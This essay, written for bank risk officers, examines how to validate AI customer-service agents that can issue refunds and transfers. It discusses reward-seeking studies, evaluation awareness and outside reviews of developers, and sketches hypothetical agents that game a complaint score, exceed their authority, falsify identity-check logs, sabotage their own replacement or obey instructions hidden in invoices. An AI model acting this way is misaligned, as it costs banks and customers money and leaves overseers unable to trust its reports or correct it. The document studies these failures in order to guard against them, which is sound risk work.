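Effective challenge of a credit-scoring model usually means that an analyst outside the development team looks for ways the model fails. The analyst may build a rival model or rerun the original on data from a recession, and can delay the launch if the results are poor. In the 2026 guidance, the regulators ask for competence, influence and independence, which replaces the incentives listed in earlier guidance.

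A bank can give the same independence and influence to someone who challenges an agent. Competence is harder to find, because the challenger must understand both payments and how language models fail. Access is another problem. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators looking for deception can no longer rely on tests that show them only a model's inputs and outputs, because models increasingly recognise tests and adapt to them. Apollo Research does this kind of evaluation and would benefit from more access, but the argument seems right. A bank that rents its model from a vendor will rarely have white-box access.

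The bank's own reviewers are easier to test. Hsu and colleagues suggest giving them materially wrong proposals, blocking the actions before they take effect, and counting how many errors the reviewers catch. They also suggest checking how long reviewers spend on each approval and how often they reject a proposal. If the validator finds from the logs that reviewers approve by reflex, it should rate the agent as more autonomous than its settings imply. Validators should test reviewers this way before accepting any argument that relies on a person to stop a bad transfer.

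Sometimes a challenge should end in a refusal to give an opinion. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) report in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one frontier model. The evaluator considered the results unreliable because the model had remarked so often that it was being tested. A bank's validator needs enough standing to withhold an opinion in the same way, even a week before launch.

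### Watching it after launch

Once a credit-scoring model is in use, the validator watches for drift. If applicants stop resembling the people in the original data, or defaults cross a threshold, the bank recalibrates the model. Periodic review is often enough because loans go bad slowly.

In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) argue that periodic reviews are too slow for agents, which need oversight in real time. An agent can empty an account between two reviews, and the vendor can replace the model. Hsu and colleagues would attach to each validation a list of changes that void it, such as a new tool or a model update that could alter tested behaviour. Narayanan and Nagaraj would have software check the vendor's version number automatically and change the agent's status when the number changes. Both ideas take little effort and handle unannounced updates fairly well if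 the vendor reports its versions honestly.

Narayanan and Nagaraj would also monitor an agent's written reasoning as it works, because an agent can keep producing the same results for new reasons. Their software compares the reasoning with an approved baseline and raises an alarm when the two diverge. In a simulation with 17 invented agents, a common way of setting the alarm wrongly flagged about 90% of the healthy agents in the top tier. A corrected method flagged only agents whose reasoning had shifted.

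That result about false alarms is useful, but the method depends on the written reasoning fairly reflecting what drives the agent. It also detects only change. If the bank recorded its baseline when the agent was already giving refunds to anyone who sounded annoyed, that habit is part of the baseline and won't trigger an alarm for as long as it continues.

### Models that side with their grader

Validation relies on inferring how an agent will behave in use from how it behaves in tests. This inference is weak if the agent's good behaviour depends on what it believes the people or software judging it will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which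 an automated grader scores what the model does.

A model that acts to please its grader looks just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of each version of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party preferred and never showed a model acting on those preferences.

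Both copies then did the same programming job. They had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete the work only by breaking that promise. The copies made from a late version broke it 87% of the time if they believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% of the time if they believed it wanted honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had become far more sensitive to the grader's supposed wishes. A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

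Højmark and colleagues also used preferences with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Over four successive versions and 14 sets of tasks, the model's tendency to favour the grader's preference grew on average, while its choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. That counts against the idea that later versions simply absorbed the documents better. In two other models, further training that rewarded cheating on software tests strengthened the tendency to favour the grader, with the average shift rising from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

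None of these numbers is an estimate for a bank's agent. The o3 versions had received no safety training, they came from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short programming exercises. Teaching a model false beliefs may also change it in unintended ways. Still, a validator who tested the late version in a setting where honesty seemed to earn a high score would have seen it keep its word nine times out of ten, but would have learned very little about what it does when something else earns the score.

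### Can models tell a test from real use?

Evaluation awareness would also undermine this inference. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. There is strong evidence that models recognise tests, but the evidence that they act on this recognition is much more mixed.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve models could distinguish evaluations from real use, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. An earlier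 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, which Li and colleagues built on, found scores of up to 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work, the kind a bank would care about most. Both studies explicitly asked the models to identify tests, and a model that can do so when asked may not check for them otherwise.

Some models remark, unprompted, that they are being tested. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models. But a validator can't measure how often models recognise a test by counting such remarks. Heidari and colleagues examined six models whose internals are open to inspection and found in each an internal signal that separated test prompts from ordinary ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the signal on a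 given prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention being tested. The signal may partly reflect differences in how exam questions and chat are written, which weakens it as evidence that a model believes it is being tested.

Whether models behave differently when they recognise a test seems to depend on the model. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5, described in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) and a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and in some cases misbehaved more. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), Abdelnabi and Salem likewise found that increasing or decreasing a model's awareness of being tested changed its decisions on safety, though the size and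 direction of the change varied between models. Bharadwaj reports work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute in which newer open models mentioned tests more often and scored as safer because of it.

Some results point the other way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which adding remarks about tests to a model's reasoning, or deleting them, had at most small effects on its answers. That is reassuring about the suspicions models state, but they may also recognise tests without saying so. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values bias their answers. When the researchers opened each prompt with a note that it was part of an evaluation, the bias fell for almost every model they tried. They infer that, without the note, the models had probably not been treating the prompts as tests.

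Suppose the agent misbehaves only in sessions it takes to be real, and it recognises 90% of tests. Only 300,000 of three million clean tests then count as evidence, and the upper bound on the misbehaviour rate rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. A bank could accept that. But the agent probably won't recognise all kinds of test equally often. A test of an ordinary refund looks like a real refund, but testing whether the agent skips the identity check while the reviewers are offline requires a staged situation, which is easier to recognise. If the agent recognises every staged test, the bank learns nothing about how the agent would behave in those situations, however many tests it runs.

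### What would make the results carry over?

A bank could respond by testing its agent unannounced, as shops and banks have long tested their staff with mystery shoppers. Employees would contact the agent through the normal channel, in the live system, and ask for transfers to accounts that the bank secretly controls. Some evidence suggests that realism helps. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes work on the insides of models, found fewer internal signs of test awareness after they made test inputs more realistic. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that the plausibility of the task matters more than the realism of the surrounding scenario. A mystery shopper would therefore need a believable reason to send a builder $80,000, and could worry less about the details of the account.

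For everyday sessions, this lets the bank infer most of what it needs from the test results, because the tests are close to a sample of real use. It helps much less with rare sessions, since even a large programme of 3,000 mystery sessions supports an upper bound on the failure rate of only one in a thousand. Replaying old customer conversations is cheaper, but the earlier model's replies can affect the test. Li and colleagues had models rewrite the last few replies in recorded conversations, and traces of the original model still affected how test-like the conversation looked, even when the last nine messages were new. A bank that tests an updated agent on its predecessor's sessions may have the same problem.

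Interpretability addresses the question more directly. If researchers can find the internal signal for "this is a test", they can suppress it, rerun the tests and see whether behaviour gets worse, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. A large change is a good reason to distrust the original results, but a lack of change is harder to interpret because the researchers may have suppressed the wrong thing. The Transformer Circuits researchers acknowledge that they cannot check their measurements of test awareness against the truth, since nobody can observe what a model believes. For now, these methods are better at exposing a misleading test than at certifying a good one, and they need access that the bank probably lacks.

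Live monitoring avoids the inference because it observes the agent in use. But Højmark and colleagues count a live monitor as another kind of grader, so an agent that wants to please graders will behave well for as long as it believes the monitor is working. A bank might reasonably accept this for refunds, because it can compare every refund with the ledger, which the agent doesn't write, and reverse the bad ones. It would have to keep monitoring indefinitely, since a good record under monitoring wouldn't justify stopping.

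Transfers to other banks are different because they cannot be reversed once they leave the bank. In a later part of their work on financial stability, Nagaraj and Lee prove that, in their model, the chance of an irreversible disaster eventually happening is the same under every policy of monitoring and intervention. Only measures taken in advance can reduce that chance. The proof assumes that nothing done at run time influences whether the irreversible step goes through. This assumption nearly implies the conclusion, but it fairly describes a payment that leaves the moment the agent sends it. The bank can make the assumption false by holding outgoing transfers for an hour. A monitor that catches a bad transfer within the hour can cancel it, much as it would reverse a bad refund.

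## What can a firm learn from the AI developer's own assurances?

Most banks build their agents on a language model trained by another company, so that developer holds most of the evidence about the model's alignment. A bank can learn from what the developer publishes how the model behaved in the developer's tests and how worried the developer is about it. But the bank will learn very little about how the model will behave with its own instructions, tools and permissions, and it can seldom check the developer's account.

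### How banks manage a supplier

Third-party risk management is the practice of controlling the risks a firm takes on when it relies on other companies. Guidance that US bank regulators issued in 2023 follows the relationship from planning and the choice of a supplier through to its end. (The regulators proposed new guidance in 2026 and were still taking comments in November.)

Suppose the bank wants to run its customer-service agent on Claude, Anthropic's model. It starts with due diligence. Before signing, it reviews Anthropic's finances, data security, own suppliers and record of incidents, and asks for test results on the model. Then it negotiates the contract. For this agent, the most useful terms are probably advance notice of model updates, the right to stay on an older version while the bank tests the new one, and prompt reports of incidents. Once the agent is live, the bank monitors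 whether Anthropic keeps to the terms. The bank also needs an exit plan, such as a second model it has already validated or enough staff to take over the agent's queue.

A contract can get the bank information, but it is unlikely to shift much of the loss to the supplier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $40 per million output tokens. A session with 50,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens costs 60 cents, so a million sessions a year cost $600,000. Software suppliers often cap their liability at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, the bank could recover the cost of at most seven $80,000 transfers, while Nagaraj and Lee's simulated bank loses about 660 such transfers a year. The bank would also have to show that the supplier was at fault, which is hard when the bank wrote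 the instructions and granted the permission.

Many banks are further removed from the evidence because they buy a finished agent from a software company that rents the model. Unless the contract forbids it, that company could switch models without telling the bank.

According to the OCC, the agencies' April guidance on model risk discusses how to validate vendor products, but it excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank therefore has federal guidance on validating a credit score it buys, but not an AI agent. The guidance on third parties has no such exclusion, since it covers any business arrangement with another company. As a result, a bank has more guidance for an agent it buys than for one it builds.

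In its November framework, the OCC (2026) puts vendor risk in the assurance pillar, which is meant to provide evidence that controls keep working. This makes sense because the AI developer holds most of the evidence about its product. Morrison Foerster expects examiners to consider vendor management, among other things, and notes that a bank may need to revisit privacy whenever the model or its provider changes.

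### What developers publish

Developers publish several kinds of document that a bank could use in due diligence. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the tests the developer ran on it. A safety framework sets out what the developer will do if its models reach certain capability thresholds, such as being able to help make a biological weapon. In a risk report, the developer argues at length that the risk from its models, including unreleased ones, is acceptable. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must also describe its risks in a securities filing. Investors can sue over a material misstatement in the filing, so it may be the most carefully checked of the four, though it covers risks to investors.

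The developer sets the thresholds in its safety framework and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to two thresholds since the company's previous report. A banker might compare this to a borrower being able to rewrite its own loan covenants, though Anthropic did disclose the changes.

In much of the August report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all its behaviour without Anthropic knowing. It acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Nearly all of the argument about safeguards concerns use inside Anthropic, where a misaligned model could interfere with research or with the training of its successors. No more than two pages cover use by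 customers. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from that use unlikely by comparison, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

Anthropic's report gives a bank reason for comfort only about catastrophes. An agent that occasionally loses the bank $80,000 does far less harm than the kind Anthropic has in mind, so every claim in the report could be true of a model the bank would regret using.

### One alignment assessment, read by a risk officer

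The bank in this example would rent Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards don't cover refunds or transfers, so what Anthropic reports about the alignment of Mythos is relevant to the bank's agent.

In its *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, dated 1 September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It had become less certain after disclosures of incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. A risk officer would recognise a rating, a change in the rating and a reason for the change. According to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November card presents alignment risk as an update to earlier findings and also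 covers agent safety, including prompt injection.

The most useful figure for a validator may be one on evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, explains how Anthropic arrived at it. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal signals reviewed each transcript from Anthropic's automated behavioural audits, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the signals connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, another recent Claude model.

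Taken literally, this means the model treated the situation as a test and acted on that belief in more than two in five audits. But cheema complains that the wording leaves it unclear how common the awareness was, and that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how it changed behaviour. The model might have become more honest, or just more cautious, and the change could be small. A bank renting the model could hardly have produced the 43% figure itself, because it cannot see the internal signals. Even with the figure, the bank can't correct its own test results without knowing the direction and size of the effect.

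The table sets some of the risk officer's questions against these documents.

| Question about the customer-service agent | What Anthropic's documents offer | What the bank still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Might the model work against its operators? | A rating of low for catastrophic risk | Whether it has costly small habits, such as refunding anyone who sounds annoyed |
| Does it act differently in tests? | The 43% figure | Whether it behaves better or worse as a result, and whether it recognises the bank's own tests |
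| Could a fraudster's invoice take it over? | Tests of prompt injection | Whether an attack works through the bank's document reader and payment tool |
| What could it do with our permissions? | Nothing | Which accounts and payment systems its login reaches |
| How much could we lose in one session? | Nothing | The largest transfer the payment software allows |
| How long do these results hold? | A new system card for a new version | Which version the agent is running today |

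The bank could answer the questions about permissions and transfer limits without Anthropic's help, and those answers would do the most to limit its losses. It depends on Anthropic for information about the model's aims, and that information goes out of date quickly. Anthropic issued the September and November cards only 69 days apart. At that pace, a bank that takes a quarter to validate a new version would always finish after Anthropic had replaced it.

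### What outside evaluators found at Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has repeatedly checked Anthropic's work, and a reader needs to look closely at what each check covered. Before Mythos 5.1 was released, METR (2026) evaluated how well it could do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff, but it also had ten business days to try the model itself. In the September card, Anthropic mentions that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment, but this refers to automated research. A risk officer who skims the card could easily mistake this agreement for outside confirmation that the model is aligned.

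The terms of these evaluations also limit their independence. According to METR (2026), it was not paid for its work on Mythos 5.2, which removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft before METR approved the final text.

One METR review did address alignment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but did neither. Such a review can find flaws in Anthropic's argument, but not problems in the model's behavior that Anthropic missed or left out.

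METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February risk report that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but did not think the report's evidence established this. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen no other evidence. Part of Anthropic's case was a survey of its own staff, which METR criticised for its small sample and its framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". This is a good example of what bankers mean by effective challenge, because METR faulted the evidence even though it accepted the conclusion.

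The dispute over the August report was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's work, reports that Anthropic told the public the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the factor could plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

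In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk was low in July, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with its private estimate, but it understated the acceleration because it left out how close the estimate was to twofold and how uncertain it was. A board would expect an explanation from a chief risk officer who reported that losses were "not yet" at the limit when the best estimate was 98.5% of it.

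METR wrote that review as part of a broader study that it published the same day. Between August and October, Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews for the study. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa notes that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team. A headline figure leaves out most of this uncertainty. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

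Outsiders cannot check most of what led METR to its conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe where redactions mattered. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the alternative was no report.

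Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

This case suggests that a bank should read a developer's public documents with caution, because an outsider with access to the private version found the public one too reassuring, and a bank has no such access. If models are also improving twice as fast, a bank can expect its validation results to go out of date sooner. None of this is evidence about whether Claude would send a customer's money to the wrong account.

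METR has also attacked developers' controls, which is closer to what a bank's auditors do. METR's *Updates* records that one staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents, and another worked with Redwood Research for three weeks on OpenAI's. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Those systems monitor agents inside the two developers, so a bank could not rely on them even if they had no flaws. The bank could reasonably ask someone to spend three weeks attacking its own monitoring.

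### A shelved model and three dismissals at OpenAI

A developer can also provide evidence by refusing to release a model. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

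Those are the faults a bank would fear in an agent that can send money. OpenAI also gave something up by making this decision, so the decision is better evidence than a statement of principles. It shows that at least one model failed the tests and that the failure had consequences. A bank that had planned an upgrade around the October release would have needed its exit plan, or at least permission to keep using the old model.

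OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Before renting it, a bank would want to know whether training had made the model more honest or had only taught it to score well on the alignment tests.

According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, citing a "breach of trust." The company said an investigation had found that the three broke policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One said they were told the problem was how they had communicated with METR, and that they replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals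 had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

A bank's due diligence team cannot settle this dispute and should not assume that either side is right. Both accounts are about how information is handled, and outside evaluation depends on employees being able to share some of it. The bank can ask any developer which employees may speak to evaluators, what they may disclose, and whether evaluators can publish without the developer's consent. Banks already ask similar questions about their own risk staff, who may withhold warnings if they fear being punished for giving them.

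### Audits, certificates and insurance

A bank that can't examine the model may look for independent certification. The best known is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To be certified, a company must show an outside auditor that it has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and the effects of its systems on people, and keeps improving how it does all this. The certificate covers the management process, so a developer could hold one even if its model falsifies logs, as long as the developer had looked for the problem in an orderly way.

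An independent audit may attest to either process or behaviour, depending on its scope. An auditor checks process by reading the developer's test procedures and interviewing its staff, and checks behaviour, at least in the cases tested, by running the bank's agent through attempted fraud. Several banks can also share the cost of one audit of a common supplier, known as a pooled audit. This would help small banks, which have little power to demand access on their own. They would learn about the supplier's model and practices, but each bank would still have to test its own agent.

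The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), whose business includes insuring AI agents, has its own standard, AIUC-1. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, discloses that the company has a commercial interest in outside assurance. AIUC-1-accredited auditors assess an agent's controls, while AIUC runs recurring technical tests and issues the certificate. The certificate attests partly to process and partly to behaviour, and it applies to a particular agent system, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation.

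So the company that writes the standard also does the testing, awards the certificate and gains when more firms want one. Bankers know a similar conflict of interest from credit rating agencies, which are paid by the companies whose debt they rate. An insurer has a reason to be strict, because it pays if a certified agent causes a covered loss. The less the policy covers, the weaker that reason is, so the bank should read the exclusions and the limit before it treats a policy as a sign of confidence. For example, a policy that pays up to $1 million per year would cover twelve bad transfers.

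AIUC argues that a developer's certificates and system cards cannot show that a particular bank has configured its agent safely. The argument is correct, though it favours AIUC's own product. The company also advises banks not to rely on an agent's written reasoning to explain why it acted. It recommends using records of what the agent read, which tools it called, which permissions it used and what happened next. This is sound advice for a bank whose agent might write a misleading account of itself, provided that the payment system and other software, not the agent, produce the records.

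AIUC's example is an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The bank restricts which tools the agent can use, limits the size of its transactions and records every call. A tester then tries to get the agent to exceed its authority, and the bank decides whether the remaining risk is within its risk appetite. A similar test of the customer-service agent's behaviour could well expose a missing limit. It would probably not expose the agent's habit of refunding anyone who sounds annoyed, because each of those refunds is within its authority, below the limit and correctly recorded.

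## Where does misalignment fit among operational risks?

Misalignment fits best as a cause of loss, but banks mainly classify losses by what happened. If an AI customer-service agent costs the bank money, staff must choose from a list of event types that covers mistakes, fraud and system failures. The list has no category for an agent that pursues a goal its operators did not choose, so a loss from misalignment is recorded under a category meant for something else. The category affects who investigates the loss and how thoroughly.

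### The definition and the seven event types

Banks define operational risk as the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from external events. This definition comes from *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* by the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors. (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets, a figure used in setting a bank's capital.) The definition includes legal risk but excludes reputational risk and strategic risk, such as a bad decision to enter a new market.

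That definition is broad enough for misalignment. When an agent gives away money, a system or a process has failed, whatever the agent was aiming at. The difficulty starts one level down, where the committee sorts losses into seven types:

- **Internal fraud:** acts intended to steal, or to get around the law or company policy, that involve at least one "internal party".
- **External fraud:** theft and deception by outsiders, including hacking.
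- **Employment practices and workplace safety:** injuries, discrimination and disputes with staff.
- **Clients, products and business practices:** failures to meet an obligation to a client, and flaws in the design of a product.
- **Damage to physical assets:** losses from natural disasters, terrorism or vandalism.
- **Business disruption and system failures:** losses when hardware, software, telecommunications or utilities fail.
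- **Execution, delivery and process management:** transactions that go wrong in processing, from typing errors to disputes with suppliers.

### What the categories are for

Banks use these types to record their losses. Under the committee's standard, a bank has to collect data on loss events of €20,000 or more. That threshold covers an $80,000 transfer to the wrong account but not a $40 refund. For each event, the bank records when it happened, when it was discovered and when the loss reached the accounts, and describes the causes in more detail for larger losses. Supervisors can ask the bank to map its past losses onto the seven types.

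Categories also structure self-assessments. The Basel Committee's guidelines *Operational risk* (2026) describe how banks rate an activity's risk before controls, the controls themselves, and the risk that remains. The head of customer operations might rate external fraud as high before controls, because the agent reads invoices from strangers, and as moderate after them. If the form has no line for an agent that misleads its reviewers, they will probably not rate that risk.

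A risk's category often also determines who has to act on it. A bank might assign external fraud to its fraud team, system failures to the technology department and processing errors to payment operations. The committee warns that a bank with an inconsistent taxonomy is more likely to miss a risk or leave nobody responsible for it.

### Six things the agent might do

The table places each of six invented cases under the nearest Basel type. Three of them would fall under a different type if an employee had done the same thing.

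| Case | What the agent does | Nearest event type | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Misreads an account number and sends $80,000 to a stranger | Execution, delivery and process management | Good: the committee lists data entry errors here |
| Gamed performance target | Refunds anyone who sounds annoyed, because its score depends on complaints | Execution, or clients and products | Loose: nothing broke, and the score went up |
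| Action beyond its authority | Finds that its login reaches the payroll system and sends a payment from there | Execution (for an employee, possibly internal fraud) | Poor |
| False report to its supervisor | Skips an identity check and logs it as completed | Execution if the bank loses money, otherwise none (for an employee, possibly internal fraud) | Poor |
| Manipulation by outside text | Obeys instructions that a fraudster hid in an invoice | External fraud | Good |
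| Deliberate sabotage | Corrupts the records that staff would need to replace it with another model | Business disruption and system failures (for an employee, internal fraud) | Poor |

The scheme works well for honest mistakes and invoices from fraudsters, the two cases unrelated to alignment. It works worst when the agent oversteps its authority, falsifies a record or deliberately does damage.

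### An insider who is not a person

The committee's examples of internal fraud include unauthorised transactions, intentional failure to report a transaction, forgery and malicious destruction of assets. An agent can do something that looks like each of these, but most banks would probably call the event a processing error or a software fault. The definition of internal fraud requires an internal party, and an agent is not an employee, nor can a court convict it. A bank could still argue that the wording on intent fits, because it refers to acts "of a type intended to" get around company policy, and a false log entry is that type of act whoever writes it.

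The two labels lead to different investigations. If an employee falsifies one identity check, investigators review everything that person has handled, since one act of concealment suggests others. An engineer who finds that a program wrote a wrong value corrects the program and closes the ticket. The agent's false entry calls for the wider search because the agent may have falsified other records for the same reason.

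A bank can decide whether to do that search by checking whether the agent's errors tend to keep reviewers away, without settling whether software has intentions. Suppose an audit finds 100 wrong log entries, and 98 of them made a session look more compliant than it was. Random errors would also make some sessions look less compliant, so 98 out of 100 is a reason to investigate. It doesn't prove concealment, because an agent that fills in "completed" by default would produce the same pattern. The auditors could separate the two explanations by checking whether the false entries cluster in sessions that a reviewer would otherwise have stopped.

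Classifying the incident as fraud would also suggest controls that a typing error would not. The Basel Committee's list of traditional controls includes a rule that staff take at least two consecutive weeks of leave. This rule is useful because fraud often comes to light while the person hiding it is away. The bank could similarly give the agent's queue to a different vendor's model for two weeks and see whether the refunds, log entries or complaints change. A second copy of the same model would be a poor substitute because it might behave the same way.

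### One event, several possible files

Even setting aside intent, an agent's bad transfer could fit several loss categories. The committee puts "model errors" under clients and products, "model / system misoperation" under execution, and "software" under system failures. Because the bank rents its model, someone might instead classify the loss as an outsourcing problem, which also falls under execution.

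Suppose the agent makes twelve bad transfers in a year, losing $80,000 on each and $960,000 in total. If staff in different departments file four under each of the three types, each type shows only $320,000. A bank that orders a review only when agent-related losses in one type pass $500,000 would not review these.

This problem is fairly easy to fix. The committee already requires documented criteria for assigning losses to types, so the bank could adopt a rule that any loss from an action the agent chose goes under execution unless an outsider deceived the agent. The rule would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would let the bank classify similar events consistently.

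### Harm that never reaches the loss record

Classifying events consistently doesn't help if staff never record them. Suppose 2% of the agent's million sessions a year end in an undeserved $40 refund. That comes to 20,000 refunds and $800,000, but each refund is far below the €20,000 threshold. The committee expects a bank to have a policy on grouped losses, so the bank could record all the refunds as one event. But someone would first have to notice that they have a common cause, which is difficult because each one looks like ordinary good service.

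Near misses are harder still. Suppose the agent skips an identity check, logs it as completed and sends the money, and the customer turns out to be genuine. According to the committee's guidelines, banks' event data typically include near misses, but nobody has lost anything here, so nothing appears in the accounts to prompt anyone to record the event. An alignment researcher would learn as much from it as if the customer had been a fraudster, because the agent's behaviour is the same in both cases.

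American bank supervision lost a category for some harms in 2026, when regulators dropped reputation risk. The OCC had announced in March 2025 that it would stop examining banks for this risk, and in April 2026 it and the FDIC put the change into a rule, which the OCC's list of bulletins titles "Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators". A June bulletin describes how the agencies removed references to reputation risk from fifteen guidance documents (OCC, 2026). The rule restricts regulators, so a bank may still manage its own reputation, and the Basel Committee wants operational risk managers to consider reputation "where appropriate".

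Most harms caused by agents still fit a risk category. A leak of customer records is a privacy breach, and an unfairly refused refund may be a compliance failure. The change mainly affects conduct that causes no direct financial loss and breaks no law. For example, an agent might insult a customer who then posts the transcript, or it might mislead a reviewer about a correct payment and the log might leak. If customers leave as a result, the bank suffers a loss that falls outside the Basel definition, and American examiners can no longer raise it as a risk to the bank's reputation.

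### Do the newer catalogues name misaligned goals?

A more recent list would make some of the agent's losses easier to classify. In 2019, ORX, an association through which financial firms share data on operational losses, published a reference taxonomy with separate top-level categories for model risk, technology and conduct. But the taxonomy predates AI agents that can send money, and it has no category for a system's goals.

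FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026) is much closer to the bank's situation. Members of FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, wrote it for financial firms that use generative AI. Version 3, dated 26 October, lists 24 risks, of which 11 are operational, 10 concern security and 3 are regulatory. Its entry on authorisation bypass describes a customer-service agent that should only look up balances but finds that it can also reach the payment system. Other entries cover instructions hidden in documents and vendors that change a model without notice. The framework also includes reputational risk, because a flaw in an AI system can affect thousands of customers almost at once.

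The FINOS entry titled "Inadequate System Alignment" covers systems that look up the bank's documents and then give answers that are inaccurate, too confident or outside their remit, as when a service chatbot starts giving investment advice. The causes it describes include documents too long for the model to take in and gaps in what the documents cover. A risk officer who searched the catalogue for "alignment" and assessed this entry could reasonably believe they had dealt with the subject, but the entry doesn't cover the agent's refund habit.

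FINOS describes how an agent compromised by an attacker can feed false information to other agents. It attributes authorisation bypass to misread requests, hidden instructions and weak access rules. It has no entry for an agent that, without an attacker's involvement, pursues its own goal or hides its actions from its overseers.

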